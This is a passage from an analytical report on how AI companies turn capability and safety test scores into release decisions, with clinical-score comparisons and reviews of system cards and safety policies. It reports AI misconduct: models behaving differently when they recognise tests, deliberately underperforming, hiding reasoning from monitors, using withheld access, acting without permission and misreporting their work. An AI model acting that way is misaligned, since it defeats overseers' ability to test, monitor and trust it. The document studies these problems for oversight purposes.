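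The trial could overstate the danger because, as Anthropic points out, a person with a perfect written protocol may still fail in the laboratory. It could also understate the danger, because a determined group would have much longer than 16 hours. The threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training, who might gain more than PhD biologists because they know less, or less because they can't spot the model's mistakes. Only a trial with such people doing laboratory work could settle this, and it would be slow and expensive.

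Hacking tests are closer to real misuse, because a model that finds an unknown flaw in real software and writes a working attack has already done much of what a criminal would need it to do. Tests on simulated networks are less realistic. Anthropic notes that the networks in its outside tests lacked active defenders, which makes an attack easier. More generally, Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to draft American guidance on testing, mentions a growing number of field reports in which agents' results in real use did not match their benchmark scores.

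### When a model recognises a test

Models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, perhaps because the situation is artificial or resembles tests described in their training data. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It especially weakens tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently otherwise.

If a model can recognise tests, they could provide much less evidence about its ordinary behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests. We can then be fairly confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time in similar situations. But if it recognised 900 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves, and the upper limit on its misbehaviour rate rises to about 3%.

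OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its findings on how well the model respects restrictions. OpenAI looks for passages in which the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, but this detects only awareness that the model writes down. Anthropic has also looked for signs of unwritten awareness in Mythos Preview's internal workings.

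High scores on tests of ability are less vulnerable. A model cannot fake a working attack on a browser, so a high score remains good evidence of danger. A low score would be misleading if the model had deliberately done badly. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly without its monitors noticing when testers told it to, but this does not show that Astra does so unprompted.

A model can also behave well in a test but badly in use simply because the test does not resemble real use closely enough. During internal use, early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless shortcuts, including using access that staff had deliberately withheld. Anthropic's automated tests had not shown how serious this could be, because they poorly imitated long sessions on networked computers.

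### Which of these faults do clinical scores share?

| Fault in an AI test | Closest clinical counterpart |
|---|---|
| Variation between runs | Two coma scores for the same patient, minutes apart |
| Weak elicitation | An examiner who does not fully rouse a drowsy patient |
| A different snapshot | A patient who improves on the way to hospital |
| Disagreement between experts | Doctors who assign different ASA classes |
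| Distance from real harm | A clot score that barely predicts clots |
| Saturation | A brain injury in a patient who scores the full 15 for consciousness |
| Evaluation awareness | Staff who work differently while researchers time them |
| Contamination | None for a score like GRACE |

The first five counterparts are close, though hospitals can study theirs in hundreds of patients and an AI company has only a few models.

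The coma scale and dangerous-capability tests both have a maximum score, but saturation affects them differently. The coma scale dates from the 1970s and still distinguishes between patients because their range of alertness has stayed much the same. AI companies keep building more capable models, so a test that was informative for one model may be useless for the next. Companies may have stopped using a test by the time researchers have properly studied its reliability.

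Contamination and evaluation awareness differ more fundamentally from any problem in clinical scoring, because a model may have learned about the test from its training text. Publishing the GRACE formula does not change a patient's creatinine. Clinical staff may work more carefully when observed, but the score does not usually measure them.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is, while contamination can make it look more dangerous, so no simple rule can correct a published percentage. Company leaders therefore have better reason to set a score aside than a cardiologist has with GRACE, but they can also more easily blame the test for a result they dislike. To judge whether they had good reason, an outsider would need to know at least how many tasks and runs the score was based on, what tools and time the model had, which snapshot the company tested, and whether the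 answers were public.

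## Reviews of published safety documents: how scores become conclusions

Someone auditing an AI release has to work from what the developer publishes. Most capability thresholds are described in words, so the auditor also needs the developer to explain why a model's test results put it above or below a threshold. Several outside reviewers have looked for these explanations.

### Which tests companies report

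In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared what eight companies had disclosed about testing one recent model each. The table counts the entries in this comparison.

| Danger | Companies that reported testing for it | Companies that did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 5 | 3 |
| Cyberattacks | 5 | 3 |
| Automated AI research | 3 | 5 |
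| Scheming and other misaligned behaviour | 4 | 4 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported tests for all four dangers, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba reported none. Meta wrote that experts had tested whether Llama 4 could help with weapons, but gave no details. xAI named its biology tests and published the scores, but did not relate them to any threshold in its safety framework. Only three of the five companies that reported testing for biological weapons connected the results to a threshold, and only Google DeepMind did so for cyberattacks. It placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below its thresholds but above one of the lower "alert" levels that serve as early warnings.

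A company can complete a heading without telling the reader much. The system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini has a passage on training data that lists public internet data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers. Anyone counting completed headings would have marked this one as present. But the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, scores OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data.

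### From test results to "below the threshold"

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies with the fullest reports, and found that they usually gave test results and a reassuring conclusion without explaining how the results led to the conclusion.

OpenAI reported that its model o3 came close to the maximum on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. It concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of its High threshold for biology, but did not explain what kept o3 below the threshold or what result would have put it above. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since a model can do very well on virology questions and still give poor advice on a whole project, but readers could not tell whether this was OpenAI's reasoning.

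Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere:

| Company and danger | What it reported | What it concluded | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyberattacks | Its Deep Research agent solved 70% of professional-level hacking challenges | Its models did not succeed often enough to be dangerous | The success rate that would be enough |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently help with the hardest stages | How the scores relate to those stages |
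| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Low scores | Its models were not dangerous | The threshold, though the low scores make the conclusion plausible |
| Anthropic, biology | Several scores for Claude Sonnet 4, many with thresholds | Sonnet 4 was below the level of concern | What most of the thresholds meant and which tests mattered |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than a model that had passed two of three simulated networks | It had ruled out dangerous abilities | How many networks Opus 4 passed |

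Stein-Perlman wrote that Google did not compare Gemini's biology scores with human performance, but the Future of Life Institute later credited Google's model card with including human and expert baselines. Google may have added the baselines between the two reviews, or the reviewers may have counted different things as a baseline.

Stein-Perlman also argues that the companies' testers often failed to draw out a model's full ability. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for the next. METR had already got 0.51 from the older version on the same tasks. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same version, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two versions. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Outside researchers also repeated some of Meta's hacking tests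 with better methods, and the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's tests could not have shown that its model was safe, though Stein-Perlman does not think it was dangerous.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked and says there is too little public information for a systematic analysis. The examples show how large the errors can be, but not how common they are.

One reader defended the companies' high bar for calling a model dangerous, arguing that current tests require little long-term memory and no learning on the job, so a high score may be weak evidence of ability at real work. The argument is reasonable, but readers can't know that the companies relied on it unless the companies say so. The same reader still could not understand why Anthropic had judged that Opus 4 might be dangerous and Sonnet 4 was not.

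A reader may also have to compare several reports to interpret one result. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic described its LAB-Bench biology test as saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It did not repeat this warning for the Claude 4 models and wrote only that they scored below the test's threshold.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company's safety framework might explain how it reached its conclusion when the system card does not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. By these criteria, a good framework states how much risk the company will accept, what measurement would indicate that level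 of risk, and how strong the safeguards must then be. It also commits the company to pause if it cannot put those safeguards in place.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that combined the best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Such phrases commit a company to very little, so an outsider can't use them to predict a decision or to check one afterwards.

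The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. The order of the companies also depends on what reviewers count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a website run by Stein-Perlman, gave them 5% and 20%. Stelling and colleagues counted only commitments in the companies' frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch also considers the companies' actions and other publications.

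It is hard to know how reliable the scores are. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results. The team then revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but nobody can calculate a kappa without separate ratings, and another team might have reached quite different scores. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

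### A safety case under review

Google DeepMind has published one unusually full argument from scores to a conclusion. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind's concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way, in three steps:

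1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as good at hiding its actions as the most skilled humans, and to have a basic understanding of its own situation.
2. In tests of stealth and situational awareness, Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly.
3. It therefore lacks at least one ability that it would need.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case with methods from other safety-critical industries. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They looked for gaps in the logic, checked the cited evidence and wrote counterarguments. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

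The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. The tests themselves probably had some role in the decision. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's model card lists tests of stealth and situational awareness and reports that the model had not reached the related thresholds. But readers cannot tell from a published card whether anyone who approved the release relied on the safety case built from those tests.

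Barrett and colleagues also found that the safety case never defines "severe harm". They had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

Their main objection to the argument is that severe harm may not require exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary checks although nobody was hiding anything.

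CrowdStrike is the better example because it caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone, whereas Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own limit of $1 billion. Both were accidents, and a model trying to cause such a failure might still need stealth to hide its preparations. But if a careless mistake can get through, a deliberate one that looks the same might too, so DeepMind needs more evidence for its first step than a comparison with human employees.

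On the second step, Barrett and colleagues judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model did poorly at the particular tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities it would need in real use. They considered expressing the strength of the evidence as likelihood ratios but did not publish figures because the inputs were too subjective.

Barrett and colleagues wrote a deliberately hostile review. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people who assess their own product. They also applied the standard for a real deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant the case only as research. One of their objections, that tests of behaviour alone can never give enough assurance when the stakes are this high, would count against every AI company. They nevertheless praise DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly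 than most companies do. Nobody could have found these gaps in a report that contained only scores and a conclusion.

The two reviews are not fully independent, because Henry Papadatos of SaferAI helped to plan this one and co-wrote the scoring of the frameworks.

### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic has changed how it draws conclusions from scores. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a new model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold. Anthropic used some tests to "rule out" a threshold and others to "rule in" one. If the company could not make its case, whether the results were alarming or only ambiguous, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply stronger safeguards.

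Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (effective 24 February 2026) replaced this with an overall judgement of risk. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models. In it, the company describes what the models can do, how someone could misuse them and how well the safeguards work, then judges whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
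|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic has to argue | The model is unlikely to reach a threshold | How large the overall risk is, and whether the benefits justify it |
| If the evidence is ambiguous | Assume that the model has passed the threshold | Explain the uncertainty in the company's assessment |
| If the required safeguards are not ready | Use equivalent interim measures, or withdraw the model | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
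| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, with approval from the board and an oversight trust if the argument depends heavily on competitors' risks |

Version 3.0 keeps some fixed responses. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. If it has a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

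The older policy also relied on judgment. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its decisive tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. People then had to judge whether the evidence was good enough, but the policy still specified what happened if it was not.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was either low or high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also argued that it could not provide the strongest safeguards alone, and that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose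 its ability to do safety research.

The first reason does not justify the change by itself. Ambiguous test results are a reason to describe the evidence more fully, but version 2.2 already required Anthropic to assume the worst when results were ambiguous. Anthropic needed the argument about competitors to explain why it dropped that rule. The reasons are connected, because the company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, and an ambiguous result persuades few people.

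The main objection, made by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the new policy makes it easier to release a model despite an unacceptable risk. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have visibly breached the old policy and might have brought public criticism or regulation. Anthropic could now report that the risk was too high and explain why it was releasing the model anyway, which Williams and Freund expect to provoke a weaker reaction. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

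They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy contained an escape clause that let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The burdens that followed from passing a threshold also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed one. A doctor who fears blame has a similar incentive not to calculate a score that might be high.

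The change probably makes Anthropic's reports more candid, but it weakens the connection between a score and what the company must do. Later versions have made one threshold more precise without restoring that connection. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model passes the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. As before, a doubling in the pace of AI progress also triggers the threshold if automation is a plausible cause. For example, if progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 each year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81. But the company's planned response is mainly security projects, monitoring, further tests and externally reviewed reports, and it has no general duty to stop.

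### Missing and late documents

Sometimes an outsider has no document to examine. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. xAI published the card in August. The company's draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, also published in August, omitted those thresholds. This does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of the scores, but an outsider who read only the final version would see no conflict between the scores and the release.

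The case against OpenAI is less clear. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more capable GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 but published a system card only for Thinking. They noticed the gap by accident, after spending $6,000 running biology tests on an earlier Pro version instead of the cheaper model they had meant to test.

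According to a later correction, GPT-5.4 Pro is probably the Thinking model with extra software that runs several attempts and selects the best answer. OpenAI had given that explanation for the missing card for an earlier product, o3-pro, and referred readers to the o3 card. The company does not appear to have answered the charge about GPT-5.4 Pro.

That explanation is not enough, because extra attempts can make a large difference to what a model can do. OpenAI itself had run biology tests on GPT-5 Pro because extra computing could raise the scores of a model already near its High threshold. The title of the post goes too far, since OpenAI had tested the underlying model and may have tested GPT-5.4 Pro privately. But OpenAI had not published safety results for the strongest version customers could buy. Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic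 risk, mainly because OpenAI's existing filters also applied to it.

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* (2026) argues that Anthropic probably broke one rule in version 3.0 of its policy and may have broken another. The first requires the company to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. The second requires it to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect, and published its discussion 42 days later, on 7 April.

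The argument about the first rule depends on what "publicly deploy" means. Some partner companies had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, so if their access was a public deployment, the discussion was late. One commenter replied that the phrase naturally means access for the general public, who could not use Mythos Preview even after the announcement. But Anthropic's system card cites the rule for public deployments in explaining why the company wrote the discussion. This suggests that Anthropic thought the April release counted, and it is hard to see why access for about 40 more organisations would be public if access for the first partners was not.

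The second rule has a larger loophole, because the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that the model poses significant additional risks, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. The company was about 12 days late if it decided on the first day, but on time if it decided after 8 March. Anthropic described the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is a significant additional risk.

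Anthropic does not appear to have replied. In May 2026 it changed its rules for updates on individual models between Risk Reports, but its summary of the change does not mention the dispute. A delay of a few weeks may have done no harm, but outsiders could not determine whether the company had kept a fairly simple promise about publishing a document. A promise to act on a risk judgement would be even harder for them to check.

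### Evidence that companies do not publish

Companies have test records, risk analyses and internal messages that none of these reviewers saw. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with careful practices and a vague framework could score below one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. Barrett and colleagues did not have a hazard analysis from DeepMind and did not know whether one existed. A published argument may therefore have a gap because the company's reasoning has one, or only because the company chose not to disclose everything.

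Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of where a model fails at making a weapon could help someone fill in the missing steps. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a company should at least state that further evidence exists, explain what it contributes to the argument, and show that evidence to trusted reviewers. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers, who see a nearly complete Risk Report, only when a model is highly capable and the public report omits important information. None of Anthropic's models required such a review when the policy came out. Since April 2026, the company's oversight trust has also been able to request one.

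Even a reviewer who saw every document might not learn whether a score influenced a release. A company can write a convincing argument after it has decided, just as some of the Dutch heart specialists used scores to justify treatments they had already chosen. Stein-Perlman asks companies to state how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. If a company published that statement before it ran the tests, outsiders could compare it with the results and the decision.

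## Release decisions of 2025 and 2026: what the scores changed

Two kinds of evidence could show that a score influenced a release: a commitment made before the result, or a plan that changed after it. Only a few releases have either, and nearly all of those are from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Astra and the Critical rating

Before Astra, OpenAI had never rated a model above High for cyberattacks. In early August 2026, a few days of internal tests showed a large improvement in hacking. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from these results and experts' assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

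Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so the rating affected work on Astra before anyone outside the company could use it. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

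On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical level and wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. It released the model two days later. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that a limited set of organisations got Astra first and that all paying subscribers would follow within days. Advanced hacking work was open at first only to a small group of testers, and later to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

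Besides the scores, a security incident gave OpenAI reason for caution that summer. Shortly before the August tests, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of those agents, but the incident also affected its development. The table separates the causes as far as OpenAI's accounts allow.

| Step | What prompted it |
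|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some frontier training, including some of Astra's | The Hugging Face incident |
| Longer hold on large training runs for later versions of Astra, until 28 August for the largest | The incident |
| Pause in internal Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | The cyber results |
| Encrypted copies of the model, and monitors that alert staff who can stop its work | Both |
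| Delay to parts of development and to the release | Probably both |
| Advanced hacking work limited to a few testers at launch | The cyber results |

The delay is the hardest step to attribute to either the scores or the incident. OpenAI used the time to improve its protections against hackers who might misuse Astra and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. The incident had drawn attention to the danger of unauthorised actions, and the high scores indicated that both dangers were more serious. If Astra had been no better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would still have tightened its training controls and might still have released Astra late. But it would have had much less reason to pause internal work on Astra in particular, and no need to argue that its safeguards were good enough for a Critical model.

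The scores therefore changed what OpenAI did, though perhaps not by much. Astra came out 27 days after the first warning. The limits on hacking help were also only partly new, because OpenAI was already treating ordinary users and defenders very differently before any model reached Critical. In tests that OpenAI reports in the system card, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, the figures were 5% and 90%.

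It is also hard to identify a single score that decided the rating. OpenAI suspected that Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench was inflated, and the company's definition of Critical contains no pass mark. The expert-led tests seem to have mattered most. Experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours it had broken out of a browser, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the official version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. It took full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

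Irregular, the outside tester that saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, still found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest. OpenAI could have defended a rating of High on these results alone, and might well have done so if the browser and operating system attacks had failed.

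A later check supports the rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute dated 1 December 2026, found that both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result is good evidence of what Astra can do but not of whether OpenAI was right to release it.

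### Scores that did not hold Astra back

Astra's system card also contains biology results, and for these OpenAI does publish thresholds. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI gives a second score that counts each refusal as correct, to estimate the most the model could do.

| Biology test | Threshold for High | Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
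| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The adjustment raises the third test's score above its threshold, so Astra passed three of the four tests instead of two. OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. It would probably have concluded the same with two passes, because it already had High safeguards for biology in place and would have needed a good reason to remove them. This is like the patient in the threshold model whom the doctor should treat whether the score is high or low.

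OpenAI also ran four tests for the Critical level in biology, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all of them. It came closest on a test of predicting how well altered viruses assemble, scoring 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. Three of the four tests were new. OpenAI set their thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. Such thresholds are much more convincing if a company sets them before it sees the results, since otherwise it can set them just above the model's scores.

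One set of results got worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read to catch misbehaviour, and less likely to put incriminating information in it. According to The Stack, Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on AI that improves itself, called this "an important decrease in monitorability". Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes another employee, Marcus Williams, as "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked.

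OpenAI released Astra anyway. It added monitoring wherever customers' versions of the model use tools, with some exceptions, and argued that a model's own good behaviour is the main protection. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring if Astra misbehaves less, but if the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, a model that reveals less there would also receive fewer flags.

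Carroll urged companies to agree on limits on how difficult a model may become to monitor. No such limit applied to Astra, which may be why a worse result on monitoring led to extra precautions, while a better result on hacking led to a pause. Kentucky's judges similarly responded more to a risk score once the law attached a recommendation to it.

### The model OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had aimed for an October release. The new model was better than its predecessor at completing long tasks without help, but did worse on tests of honesty about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools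 when that might be unsafe.

This is stronger evidence of influence than the August delay, because OpenAI gave up both a more capable model and a planned release date. The scores measured behaviour rather than dangerous ability, but the two are connected. Once a model is good enough at hacking to be rated Critical, OpenAI has to guard against harmful actions the model takes on its own, so a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a poor candidate for release.

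Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The phrase suggests a near miss, so a slightly better result might have led to a release. An outsider would need the scores and the pass mark to check that.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. There had been many reports of AI agents misbehaving that summer, and CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) notes that the company was about to hold its annual developer conference. The cancellation may also have done OpenAI little harm, because it was already working on better models. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new model than under the October plan.

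EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High level for speeding up AI research, while GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, did not. In September the first Astra was below that level and scored 78% on a test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own experiments. The new rating seems to have had some effect, since *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review by a blogger who covers most major system cards, lists a new part of the safeguards section that covers threats from self-improvement. But OpenAI launched both models on the same day, so the higher rating did not delay Astra relative to Sol.

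OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates the tests that informed each rating from "additional informational assessments". This addresses part of Stein-Perlman's complaint that readers could not tell which tests mattered.

### Claude Opus 4 and a rule for ambiguous results

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it had given any earlier model. The company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was capable of seriously helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not concluded that the model could do this, but its policy at the time required it to assume the worst when the evidence was ambiguous. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the step as precautionary.

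The safeguards included filters that check requests and answers in real time, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had publicly outlined them in October 2024, seven months before it used them, so it had planned the response before it had the result. It released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 without these safeguards, because it judged Sonnet 4 to be below the level of concern. A lower result for Opus 4 would probably have led to weaker safeguards too. But staff may have expected the larger model to need more protection before they tested it, in which case the tests only confirmed their view.

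Anthropic changed what the rule required eight days before the launch. Under the revised policy, the stronger security standard no longer had to cover theft by sophisticated insiders. This may have been a sensible clarification of what the company could achieve, but it made the safeguards easier to provide just before Anthropic had to provide them. A reader who checked only the capability threshold would have missed the change.

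### Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

In February 2026, under the same policy, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the system card's description of "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". Anthropic still decided that the model was below the threshold, based mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

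The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in the respondent's own field.

| Answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely, even with three months of work on its tools and setup | 11 |
| Likely with three months of such work | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Some of the five who gave the last two answers had also made seemingly inconsistent statements, such as that the model probably could not handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five. Each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

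It was reasonable to check inconsistent answers, but if Anthropic questioned only the people who said yes, the check could only lower the number of yes answers. Someone among the other 11 might have said no because they set the threshold too high, and the check would have missed it. Mowshowitz asks whether staff might have taken the call as a reminder not to say yes. The sample of 16 people is also small. Based on the original five yes answers, the share of similar staff who would say yes could be from 14% to 56% (95% Wilson interval), and with no yes answers it could still be as high as 19%.

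Mowshowitz also objects that the survey asked the wrong question. Staff were supposed to say yes only if they thought replacement was more likely than not. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16, although few people would call a 40% chance unlikely. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to rule the ability out completely. The policy was less strict and required only an argument that the model was unlikely to have reached the threshold. A survey that asked for probabilities would have been more useful under either standard.

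Staff estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, which raises doubts about the survey's reliability. Some of that spread may be real, because people do different jobs. But some of it probably comes from respondents interpreting the question differently, as can happen when two doctors assign the same patient different ASA classes.

The evidence on both Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 was ambiguous under the same policy, but Anthropic treated Opus 4 as though it had crossed its threshold and Opus 4.6 as though it had not. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the Opus 4.6 decision "totally against the spirit" of the company's original policy and thought the original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt.

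A different ruling might have changed less than Barnett suggests. Under the policy of February 2026, crossing the threshold required the stronger security standard and a written explanation of how Anthropic had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. Opus 4.6 already had the stronger safeguards. Anthropic had also promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The company had therefore done much of what a positive ruling required, partly because it considered the assessments behind the negative ruling too subjective to rely on alone. Mowshowitz agreed with the release but thought the process was breaking down.

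Outside testing was inconclusive. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test an early version of the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not reach a formal assessment in the time it had because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

Chris Painter of METR thinks developers are running out of tests that can rule out danger, and worries that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in".

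### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to use it for cyber defence. This was Anthropic's most restrictive decision of the period. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks, did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the system card.

Anthropic says it decided not to release Mythos Preview to everyone mainly because, during testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The benchmark scores could hardly have been the reason. Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but Opus 4.6 had already scored 93%, and Anthropic had released that model to everyone. A working attack on a real browser might justify treating the two models differently, but a seven-point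 difference on a nearly saturated test would not.

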